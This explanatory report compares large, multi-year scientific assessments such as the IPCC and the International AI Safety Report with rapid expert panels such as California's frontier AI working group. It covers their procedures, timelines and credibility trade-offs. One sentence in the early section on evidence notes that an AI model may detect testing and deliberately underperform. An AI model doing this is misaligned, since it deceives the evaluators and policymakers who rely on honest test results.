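# Government Reviews of AI Capabilities and Risks: Large Multi-Year Assessments and Rapid Expert Panels

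## Why governments review the evidence on AI, and two ways to do it

A government review of artificial intelligence (AI) is a report that experts write at the request of one or more governments, summarizing what researchers know about the abilities of AI systems and the harm they may cause. Some reviews draw on more than a hundred contributors and appear year after year. Others come from a handful of experts who have a few weeks or months to write them. Both kinds are meant to help policymakers make decisions, such as whether to require companies to test a model before releasing it or whether to fund retraining for workers.

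Government reviews of AI mostly concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. Their capabilities change within months, so a law that takes two years to pass will apply to systems that did not exist when drafting began. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The report also cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

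Some of the evidence conflicts. One team of economists found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Another team, using Danish data, found effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The UN panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. This may be right, but the US figure covers only one age group in selected occupations, so differences in what the teams measured could explain part of the gap. An official with no training in labour economics has no good way to tell which explanation is right, and the official's own country may resemble neither Denmark nor the United States.

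Other evidence stays inside companies. The law requires developers to disclose some things, but government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and developers also largely design the testing methods. Even a full set of results needs interpreting, because a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately perform worse. Few ministries have staff who could interpret the results. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

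The panel calls the resulting problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions well, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late" to make them. A government that acts early has only weak evidence, while one that waits for strong evidence may act after the damage. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and its proposed remedies are harder and more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release. Unlike these remedies, a review produces no new evidence, but it can help officials learn sooner how far to trust a finding, though a slow review may not.

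### What an assessment is

An assessment is a review in which experts judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers, without running new experiments. The idea comes from older fields, especially environmental research. *Environmental assessment*, a glossary entry in GEO-7, part of the UN's Global Environment Outlook, says that experts apply their judgement to existing knowledge to separate what is widely accepted from what is unknown or disputed. *Definitions and analytical framework*, a chapter on ocean assessments, uses Mitchell and colleagues' broader definition of an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can identify the participants, the product and the authority that issues it. "Selected" means that the effort has a defined scope and leaves some things out. The chapter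 also allows an assessment to include new research done specifically for it, which the narrower definition excludes.

Assessing the evidence on AI differs from testing, auditing and forecasting. A tester creates new evidence by running a model on tasks and recording what it does. Assessors start from results that testers have already reported, and their expert judgement cannot fix poor tests. An auditor checks one company's conduct against a standard, whereas assessors cover a whole field and usually have no right to see anybody's files. A forecaster commits to a view of what will happen. Assessments often include forecasts, with some account of how much weight they deserve, but they mainly describe what is currently known.

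Regulators issue binding rules. The UN panel, by contrast, describes its work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a yearly assessment of general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also offers no specific policy recommendations, as the news outlet Transformer noted in its interview with him, *Yoshua Bengio*.

How useful an assessment is to a government depends on the state of the science and the policy debate when the experts begin. The National Academies' *Diversity of Assessments and Their Potential Contributions*, a US study of assessments of global environmental change, describes the range of what assessments can achieve. When an issue is not yet on anyone's agenda, an assessment may only be able to put it there, as the Villach report of 1986 did for climate change. When a debate is stuck on rival scientific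 claims, an assessment can settle them if the research is strong enough to support an answer. The research on AI often isn't strong enough, and an assessment can then realistically offer only a clearer account of who disagrees about what and a list of what to study next, which is still useful.

### Large assessments and rapid panels

A large assessment has formal stages, outside review and at least a hundred contributors, counting everyone who writes, advises on or formally reviews the report. A rapid panel is a small group of experts whom a government asks to report within weeks or months.

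Whoever commissions a review makes several choices that need not go together, so real bodies don't fall on a single line from big and slow to small and quick. The choices include how many people contribute, how many stages a draft goes through, how long the work may take, who reviews the draft, who (if anyone) must approve it, and how often the exercise repeats.

A large group produces the International AI Safety Report at close to the pace of a small one. The UK government commissioned what became the report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version was ready six months later for the next summit, in Seoul (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*). The second full edition, published in February 2026, brought together over 100 experts.

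A review can easily become small and slow by accident. An interviewee in *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013), a study of scientific advice on biodiversity, recalled the UK National Ecosystem Assessment, a two-year process that relied on volunteers. By the end of the thirteenth month, the interviewee said, people had put in so much that they could not keep it up, and it became "survival of the fittest". This is one person's memory of one project, but it is a reason to ask how many contributors a long review has at its end as well as at its start.

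Approval procedures vary just as much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses line-by-line approval, in which governments must agree on each sentence of a report's summary before publication. Its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, also requires member states to approve summaries, but typically in less detail. At UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, governments review drafts but do not approve them. In this lighter arrangement, called government review, governments submit written comments that the authors must consider but need not accept.

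Pouget and colleagues say the IPCC's whole process takes five to seven years and argue that involving policymakers in drafting can slow the work down. Even at the slower of the two doubling rates above, the length of software tasks within reach of AI would double more than eight times over a five-year cycle. The safety report has many contributors but doesn't need government approval, and its schedule is short. This is consistent with the idea that government approval causes the delay and the number of contributors matters little, but it does not prove it, because the two bodies also differ in scope and in the literature they accept. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed research, while the safety report also draws on other sources.

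A body can also work at more than one speed. The first full safety report came out in January 2025, and its team followed it in October with a key update, a short report between annual editions. Its authors argued in Transformer that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly publishes thematic briefs, which are short reports on one subject. It published the first on 21 September 2026, about a security breach that summer, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's next annual report is to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027, according to the UN's web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

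### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Researchers who study scientific advice commonly judge an assessment by three standards: relevance, credibility and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) builds these up from a simple case in which one scientist advises one official. The advice is useful only if it bears on a choice the official actually faces and arrives in time. This is relevance (the paper's term is salience). If a second scientist contradicts the first, the official has to decide whom to believe. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they rely on signs such as who took part and how the experts worked. Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information is scientifically sound. A second official with different interests might object that the experts framed the question around somebody else's concerns.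 Legitimacy is whether people see the process as unbiased and fair to their views and interests.

All three are judgements that an audience makes, so one government may trust a report that another doubts. A report also has to meet a minimum standard on each, because doing very well on two does not make up for failing the third. For example, some of the world's most renowned biodiversity scientists took part in the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the mid-1990s, but the governments they hoped to reach had little interest in the questions they asked and largely ignored the result. The evidence for the framework consists of case studies in fields such as water management, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. A designer can use the framework to identify what to worry about, but not to calculate how much credibility a month's delay would add.

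A measure that helps with one standard often hurts another. Credibility and relevance, for example, can conflict over how long the work should take. Sarkki and colleagues, who ran two workshops and eight interviews with scientists and policymakers, heard about a large study of the economics of biodiversity whose audience wanted figures in euros before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. A participant said it was sometimes hard to find the science to support the numbers policymakers expected. The participant also said the pressure had led to very relevant messages, and the early attention later gave the scientists enough standing to be more cautious. The loss of credibility can therefore be temporary, at least if the first figures hold up.

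Credibility can also conflict with legitimacy. The IPCC's designers gave priority to credibility, through peer review and the vetting of participants. Cash and colleagues report that participants from developing countries then began to question the process because it included so few of their scientists and perspectives. Including more people addresses that complaint, but *Definitions and analytical framework* warns that participants with limited knowledge of the subject may make an assessment less credible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes balancing political legitimacy and scientific credibility as the test for the new UN panel.

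Relevance and legitimacy tend to conflict over scope. The interim safety report dealt only with the risks of advanced AI, which suited governments concerned about those risks. Many other countries care at least as much about the benefits, and Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". A wider scope would win over more countries. But Pouget and colleagues argue that it would also slow the work, give governments more to disagree about, and perhaps lead countries such as the UK and the United States to complain that the report had diluted its focus on risks. They conclude that no single institution can meet all the demands at once.

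The bodies in the table settled these conflicts in different ways. The times listed for them cover different periods. The climate figure covers the whole process, the safety report's runs from commission to interim version, and the UN panel's runs from its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, to publication on 1 July. At that meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the members a few months to produce the report because governments were to discuss it in Geneva that July (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The table has no row for rapid panels because no single body represents them.

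| Body | Size | Time to report | Last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 195 member governments; appointed scientists write in working groups | Five to seven years | Governments, line by line, for the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts; advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations | Six months to the interim version; full editions about a year apart | The chair, under the rules for the first edition |
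| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 members | About four months to the preliminary report; annual reports to follow | The members, by broad consensus |

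## How a large, multi-year assessment works: the climate model

The IPCC, founded in 1988, runs the best-known large assessment. In each cycle, which lasts several years, three working groups each write a volume, one on the physical science of climate change, one on its impacts and how to adapt to them, and one on how to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis report then combines their findings. The physical science volume of the sixth cycle, published in August 2021, is a good example of the full process because the IPCC has released dates and counts for almost every stage.

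### From outline to approved summary

The procedure comes from the IPCC's rules, *Appendix A to the Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2018). The table lists the stages and when each took place for the 2021 report. The dates come from the IPCC's history of the report and its page on the authors.

| Stage | Dates for the 2021 report | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and government approval of the outline | May to September 2017 | About four months |
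| Nomination and selection of authors | 15 September 2017 to 30 January 2018 | Four and a half months |
| Writing the first draft | February 2018 to April 2019 | About fifteen months |
| Review by experts | 29 April to 23 June 2019 | Eight weeks |
| Writing the second draft | June 2019 to March 2020 | About eight months |
| Review by experts and governments | 2 March to 5 June 2020 | Nearly fourteen weeks (the plan was eight, before Covid-19) |
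| Writing the final draft | June 2020 to May 2021 | About eleven months |
| Government comments on the summary | 4 May to 20 June 2021 | Nearly seven weeks |
| Line-by-line approval of the summary | Session ending 6 August 2021 | About seven weeks after comments closed |

The first step is scoping. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to produce the report and, if so, agree on its outline, schedule and budget.

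This lets governments influence the report before drafting begins, and some have used it to try to exclude subjects. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, governments have at times opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change. The outline still leaves authors much freedom in how they handle each topic.

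The officers of the working groups choose the authors, mostly from lists that governments and observer organisations send in, though they may add people whose publications they know. They have to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of countries, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and people who have worked on earlier reports. For the 2021 report they picked 234 volunteers from 64 countries, 63% of them new to the IPCC. Although all 234 are usually called authors, 36 were review editors, who do not write. The other 198 were responsible for the drafting, with help from contributing authors who are not included in the 234.

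Besides peer-reviewed research, authors may use selected grey literature (reports, preprints and other material that no journal has peer reviewed) and even unpublished manuscripts, if they can justify using them and reviewers can see them. Outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft, which governments receive for information only. The experts comment again on the second draft, and each government sends a single set of comments on it.

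The IPCC counted 23,462 comments on the first draft of its 2021 report, 51,387 on the second, and 3,158 in a third round. The total was 78,007, or nearly 400 for every drafting author. The comments came from 1,891 individual experts and 47 governments. The IPCC has 195 member governments, so about three-quarters of them apparently sent no comments.

Review editors make sure that authors don't skip awkward comments, which would be easy to do with so many. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, usually including one of the working group's officers and one independent expert, and none of them may write or review the chapter they oversee. They help to find reviewers, check that authors give every substantive comment proper consideration, and make sure that the text describes genuine controversies. They also attend the meetings where the writing teams discuss the results of both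 review rounds, according to an annex on roles from the IPCC (2024). They can advise a lead author on how to handle a dispute, but they do not draft the answer. Drafts are confidential during the work, but once the report is final the IPCC publishes them with the comments and the authors' replies, which gives outsiders a further check.

The assessment covers research up to 31 January 2021, a date known as the evidence cut-off. In the preface, the IPCC gives the number of publications as more than 14,000. That figure is slightly too high, since Chavelli, in *Review of the references of the WG1 contribution to the AR6*, counted 13,487 distinct references. The report came out just over six months after the cut-off, a gap known as the publication lag. For most readers the evidence is older than that lag suggests, because the next volume on the same subject will not appear before 2028 and governments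 have to use this one until then.

Governments "accept" a report's long chapters, which means they judge them comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each line. The authors remain responsible for the chapters. The summary for policymakers, a few dozen pages at most, needs "approval", which means that government representatives meet and agree on it line by line. Coordinating lead authors, the scientists in charge of each chapter, advise on whether a proposed sentence still fits the underlying text. If the agreed summary and a chapter no longer match, the authors may adjust the chapter but must list each change in writing. The full Panel cannot change a summary that the working group has approved, because all governments can attend the working group's session.

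The rules give governments five to seven working days to approve the synthesis report's own summary and go through the longer text section by section. The 2023 meeting ended two full days late. The news site Quartz described some of the arguments, drawing on a reporting service with access to the talks. Finland suggested naming fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and Saudi Arabia objected. Norway weakened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the finding that carbon pollution had to fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same numbers in a chart.

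Governments put this much effort into a short text because its sentences and figures later appear in ministers' speeches, news coverage and climate negotiations, as *Politics of approval*, another chapter on the IPCC, explains. A government that has agreed to every line will also find it harder to dismiss the summary later, even if the bargaining changed the findings.

### Confidence and likelihood

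A summary with so many readers needs a consistent way to express doubt. The IPCC therefore has its authors use calibrated language, in which certain words have fixed meanings throughout the report. One scale, confidence, runs from very low to very high and reflects how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. The other, likelihood, expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

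One sentence in the 2021 summary for policymakers uses both. It describes the rise in the frequency and intensity of hot extremes across most land regions since the 1950s as "virtually certain", and adds with "high confidence" that human-induced climate change is the main driver. "Virtually certain" means that the authors put the chance that the trend is real at 99% or more. "High confidence" means that they judge the evidence about the cause to be strong and the studies to agree, but it does not stand for a probability such as 90%.

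The words are still expert judgements, and a different team might have chosen "very high confidence". But the scales make the judgement explicit, so reviewers can object to a particular word and an official can compare claims from two chapters written by people who may never have met.

### Why a cycle takes five to seven years

IPCC assessments have become slower over time. According to the dates in Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable, the first cycle took 21 months from the panel's opening session to its synthesis report. The second and third took about four years each, the fourth five and a half, the fifth six and a half, and the sixth almost seven and a half. So a large climate assessment can involve governments without taking seven years.

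The comment periods for the 2021 report also add up to only about 29 weeks, roughly an eighth of the time from the scoping meeting to approval. Authors spent about two-thirds of that time writing and rewriting. Some of the rewriting was a response to the comments, so review took more than an eighth of the time, but the published dates don't show how much more.

Much of the delay comes from having several reports in one cycle. Governments need at least eight weeks to review a draft, and under the rules the working groups are to avoid or minimise overlap between review periods for different reports, and between these periods and the annual UN climate summit. The volumes therefore tend to come out one after another. In the sixth cycle, governments approved them in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022, and the synthesis report followed in March 2023. The start was also slow, with nearly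 two years between the opening of the cycle and agreement on a timetable. According to IPCC documents, the sixth cycle was long because of the pandemic and an unprecedented number of reports.

Three of those were special reports, which cover one subject under much the same rules as the main volumes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) lists them: one on warming of 1.5°C, which governments approved in October 2018, one on land, and one on the oceans and the frozen parts of the planet. They gave governments new material to work with in the years before the main volumes. According to GERICS's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, the ocean report alone had 104 authors and drew on 6,981 studies, about half as many studies as the 2021 volume. The *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* counts seven reports in the cycle and calls it the busiest so far.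 The work of producing special reports also helps lengthen the gap between the main volumes.

The IPCC also produces technical papers, which are quicker, with review periods as short as four weeks. They can use only material that earlier IPCC reports have assessed, so a government that wants the panel's judgement on a new finding has to wait for a special report or the next assessment cycle.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

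The seventh cycle began in July 2023. In January 2024, governments agreed to produce its synthesis report by late 2029, but they have been unable to agree on when to publish the three main volumes. In every earlier cycle, they settled the timetable in less than two years.

The argument is over whether to publish all three volumes in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028. Countries hold these stocktakes every five years under the Paris Agreement to assess their collective progress on climate change. The European Union, the small island states, the least developed countries and many others want to meet that deadline. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as favouring 2029 for the volumes on impacts and on cutting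 emissions. China and Kenya have also asked for more time.

Supporters of the slower schedule say that governments and experts in poorer countries need more time to review thousands of pages, especially when the review periods for two volumes overlap. Few governments commented on the 2021 report, which gives this concern some basis. Supporters also say that a later evidence cut-off would let in more work by researchers in developing countries, who find it harder to publish in journals. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's mandate goes beyond supplying the stocktake, and that it should not compress its work to meet an outside deadline.

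The scientists who chair the working groups replied that the overlap was intentional, because it lets experts see two drafts at once. Saint Kitts and Nevis denied that the schedule was rushed, pointing out that this cycle has fewer special reports. Luxembourg argued that the pandemic had stretched the sixth cycle and that the fifth was the fair comparison. Even the fifth cycle, though, took six years from its start to the approval of its last main volume, according to Carbon Brief's dates. A compromise that the chairs offered in October 2025 would allow five years and two months, which is close to the fourth cycle. The faster schedule is therefore tighter than the last two cycles, but the IPCC has kept to a similar one before.

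The position of the least developed countries is the best evidence against fully accepting the capacity argument. They have fewer experts and officials to spare than almost anyone, yet their negotiating group wants the reports by 2028, and its chair called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries. The burden may still be real, since these countries may simply think it worth bearing. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. Paying for more delegates would be a more direct remedy than delay. In October 2026 delegates discussed funding two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat thought could raise the cost of finishing the cycle by up to a quarter. They did not adopt the proposal, according to UA.News, a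 Ukrainian news site, which cited an article by Climate Home News.

That October session, in Addis Ababa, was the sixth in a row that failed to agree on the timetable. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries had written beforehand to criticise "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases" (AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026)). The chair suspended the meeting without agreement even on a budget for 2027. Nearly 120 of the cycle's 664 authors then signed an open letter promising to continue their work. The same split reappeared at the UN climate summit in Antalya in November, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

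Delegates resumed the session online on 1 December and agreed on the 2027 budget early on 4 December. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that they postponed the decision on the timetable until their March 2027 meeting in Singapore. The deal also delays funding for some meetings that the main volumes depend on, UA.News reported, citing Climate Home News. Writing continues without a finishing date. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in the spring that the panel needed a decision by the end of 2026 because the competing schedules start to require different meetings in 2027.

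The stocktake's technical phase runs from June 2027 to June 2028, and even under the chairs' compromise, only the physical science volume would be ready in time for it. The other two would arrive in July and September 2028, during the final, political phase of the talks. If they come later still, governments will probably rely on other sources, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between pledges and targets, which may be good but which governments will not have agreed to line by line.

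### The US National Climate Assessment

The United States has a national version of the same exercise. The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires the federal government to give Congress and the president an assessment of climate change at least every four years. The government has never kept to that interval for long. It published the first assessment in 2000 and the fifth in 2023, by which time a report every four years from 1990 would have produced about eight.

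The fifth edition has 32 chapters. It drew on 500 authors and 250 other contributors from every state, according to Meteorological Technology International's *US government releases the Fifth National Climate Assessment report*. Fourteen federal agencies took part. Federal experts, outside experts and the public all reviewed the text more than once, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also reviewed it. Public comment is the main addition to the IPCC's procedure, in which experts and governments review the text. The other large difference is that a single government runs the whole process.

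That difference mattered in 2025. On 28 April the Trump administration emailed the more than 400 contributors to the sixth edition that it was reevaluating the report's scope and releasing them from their roles (AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025)). It had already carried out mass firings at the US Global Change Research Program, the federal office that produces the assessment. It also disbanded and defunded the programme and took down the website that held the earlier editions. Meanwhile, the Energy Department published a climate report by five authors.

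In 2026 the administration reinstated the programme, and in July it appointed Matthew Wielicki as director. Green reports in *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science* that Wielicki is a geochemist with no background in climate science who has often criticised the evidence that humans cause global warming. A White House spokesperson said the aim was to ensure that the programme "fulfills its legal mandate". A sixth edition now looks likely, but with different authors and a director who disputes much of the science in the fifth.

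Wielicki's programme has also proposed amending the fifth edition, three years after its publication, to declare RCP8.5 and equivalent scenarios irrelevant to policy and keep them out of authoritative federal work. In RCP8.5, emissions keep rising and the world warms by at least 4°C. The proposal has some scientific basis, since researchers now regard the scenario as implausible and plan to drop it from the next international report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) that such scenarios are not forecasts. But Kopp wants the government to withdraw the amendment and deal with the question in the sixth edition, where authors would have to weigh the whole literature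 and submit to peer review. Nobody consulted the fifth edition's authors about amending it. The programme received about 100 comments by the deadline of 9 September and has set no date for a decision.

The 1990 Act is presumably one reason the administration revived the programme instead of leaving it closed, and it gave critics a law to appeal to. But it did not protect the process, because an administration can dismiss the authors, leave the work idle for a year, appoint new people and still say it is meeting its duty to deliver a report. The mandate may even have made the takeover more attractive, because whoever runs the programme controls a document that federal agencies use to plan infrastructure and write regulations.

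A government that wanted to make an AI assessment permanent would therefore need to protect its authors and funding as well as its existence, for instance by letting an outside body appoint the authors, or by fixing their terms and funding in advance. Sharing control among many governments also gives some protection. No single government can dismiss the IPCC's authors, but a minority of member governments has kept the panel without a timetable for almost three years.

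Some of the expertise behind the cancelled sixth edition is still being used outside government. *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), a paper in *Earth's Future*, draws on many of the scholars who had been working on that edition. The paper identifies subjects where research has advanced enough since 2023 to justify a new synthesis, and it calls for a network of national, local and sectoral assessments that would not all depend on the same federal office.

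## How a small expert panel reports quickly

A minister or agency that needs advice within weeks or months usually starts with a narrow question. The minister or agency, or a standing scientific body, then picks a small group of experts. The experts look for the most relevant evidence rather than all of it, and a few of them do most of the writing. Outsiders may get a short time to comment. The panel then delivers its report, often just before the minister or agency has to decide. The table compares these steps with those the IPCC took for its 2021 volume on physical science.

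| Step | IPCC volume of 2021 | Rapid panel | What happens to the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | About four months, with governments agreeing the outline | The sponsor sets it, sometimes in a day | Shortened |
| Choosing authors | Four and a half months of nominations and selection | The sponsor or a standing body picks them | Shortened, usually with no call for nominations |
| Searching the evidence | More than 13,000 references | Existing assessments and recent studies | Shortened |
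| Writing | About 34 months for three drafts | Weeks or months | Shortened |
| Review by outside experts | Two main rounds with 1,891 experts in all | A few reviewers, or none | Shortened or dropped |
| Government review | Comments on the second draft and the summary | None | Dropped |
| Line-by-line approval | About seven weeks after comments closed | None | Dropped |

A rapid panel saves most of its time by writing less. Dropping government approval saves less time, because the final comments and approval took the IPCC only about 14 weeks. The panel can write less because its question is smaller and somebody else has usually done the groundwork. California's 2025 report on AI, for example, took its summary of capabilities and risks largely from the first International AI Safety Report, to which 96 experts contributed. Without a recent large assessment to draw on, the California panel would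 have needed more time or produced a less thorough summary.

Large bodies can also produce quick reports, such as the safety report's key updates and the UN panel's thematic briefs. They already have authors and rules in place, whereas a new panel has to find its members first.

### Standing bodies that give quick advice

One way around that problem is to keep a body ready. The US National Academies do this alongside their ordinary format, the consensus study, which is slow. For a consensus study, staff and sponsor first agree on a written statement of task, a duration and a cost. An executive committee of the governing board must approve the plan and often changes it, according to the National Academy of Engineering. The Academies then appoint a committee provisionally. If the committee falls under federal advisory law, they promise the public 20 days to comment on its members and their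 balance, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Meetings to gather information are open to the public with few exceptions, according to the Academies' rules as reprinted in the Environmental Protection Agency's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). The committee deliberates in private, and outside experts review its draft. The website PolicyRisk gives a rough figure of 12 to 18 months for the whole process.

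The quickest format is the rapid expert consultation, which the National Academies used heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic. After Robert Kadlec, a senior US health official, asked them for advice, they set up a standing committee that first met on 11 March 2020. Its members and the sponsors drew up a list of scientific questions, and the committee answered them in short written papers. The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2020) explains that each paper still went to the Report Review Committee, the Academies' quality-control body, but for an accelerated review. The Academies had to appoint the committee only once, so each new question could go straight to its members.

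A fast-track study falls between the two. It keeps the full committee and the outside reviewers but finishes in weeks. The National Academies completed a climate study this way in 41 days in 2025. Their newer initiative, *Rapid Response to Emerging Science, Engineering, and Medicine Challenges*, uses money from a family fund and is meant to make quick advice a permanent service.

JASON, a group of several dozen mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government since 1960. It does much of its work in the summer, when its members are free from teaching. In Kemp, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *JASON Report*, the lead and two co-leads of a summer 2023 study on research security present their work for the National Science Foundation. They explain that members serve for very long periods, so the group remembers earlier problems and how it solved them. Long service also helps the group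 work quickly, since people who have worked together for years need less time to agree on how to proceed.

JASON's main safeguard is that it chooses its own members, which many government panels do not. Sponsors still pick the question and can stop paying, so the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2020) slightly overstates this protection when it argues that sponsors cannot skew the studies. In 2019 the Defense Department decided not to renew JASON's contract. Members of Congress from both parties objected (Aftergood, 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*), and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons kept the group going for another year. By late 2020 Congress was about to authorise $3 million for its overheads. JASON still depends on a few agencies wanting advice they can't control, and FAS thinks the demand for that is limited.

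Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) works faster than any of these. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it in a crisis and chooses participants to suit the problem, often a few dozen at a time. It first met about Covid-19 in January 2020, and its minutes and short papers could reach ministers within a day or two. At that pace, outsiders can check the advice only after ministers have received it, and only if the government publishes it.

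In the first months of the pandemic, the UK government published little about its scientific advisory group, SAGE. It released a list of participants only on 4 May 2020 and most of the early minutes at the end of that month, more than two months into the first lockdown. In April the Guardian had reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings, and critics asked whether the scientists could speak freely in front of him. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which met in public. Officials had said they withheld the names to protect the scientists from threats and lobbying. This was a reasonable concern, but it doesn't explain why the minutes stayed private for so long, since officials could have removed the names. The secrecy also didn't make the group faster, because publishing minutes after a meeting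 takes no time away from the experts' work.

### California's working group on frontier AI

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut it down, and to let outside auditors check their work. Newsom objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they weren't used in risky settings. The same day, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he asked three scholars to help develop "workable guardrails" based on an analysis of where frontier models' capabilities and risks were heading. The scholars were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino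 Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The choice of Li was open to criticism because she had vocally opposed SB 1047 and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Newsom shared her view of the bill and had asked her to help work out what should replace it.

The three leads brought in more people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, including the leads, two lead writers and five senior advisers, and names 24 outside experts who reviewed the draft. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, both of whom had publicly supported SB 1047. The total of 47 people is less than half of what a large assessment needs.

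The group published its draft on 18 March 2025, five and a half months after the request, and invited comments through an online form with five questions, as the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* records. It received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academics, companies and civil society groups. It published the final version on 17 June, 13 weeks after the draft.

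In those weeks, the authors strengthened their case against using computing power alone to decide which companies to regulate, added a discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees, and addressed the concern that compulsory disclosure may conflict with the First Amendment. Some commenters objected to the draft's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden evidence of harm, arguing that AI companies publish far more about their own risks. The authors kept the comparisons, but the final text warns readers not to assume that AI companies have the same motives.

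The revision also added paragraphs on recent evidence that models could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, including an Anthropic document from May 2025. The final report's newest evidence was therefore only weeks old at publication, compared with more than six months for the IPCC's 2021 volume.

The process has two weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues summarise the comments by theme without attributing them, so an outsider can't check how they dealt with a particular objection, as one can with the IPCC's published replies. The report also contains much less assessment than Newsom's request suggested. Its survey of capabilities and risks takes up about four of 44 pages, and most of the rest draws lessons from earlier industries and sets out principles for lawmakers. It leaves out AI's effects on jobs and data centres' effects on the environment. The authors had reason to keep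 the scope narrow, but a government that wanted a full picture of the evidence would also have had to read the safety report.

### What passed into SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the draft report came out. The bill had changed a good deal by the time Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after his veto. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

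The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), partly confirms this. Five of its opening findings repeat principles from the report almost word for word. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. The law also follows Bommasani and colleagues' recommendation to combine compulsory reports of harmful incidents from developers with voluntary reports from users. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

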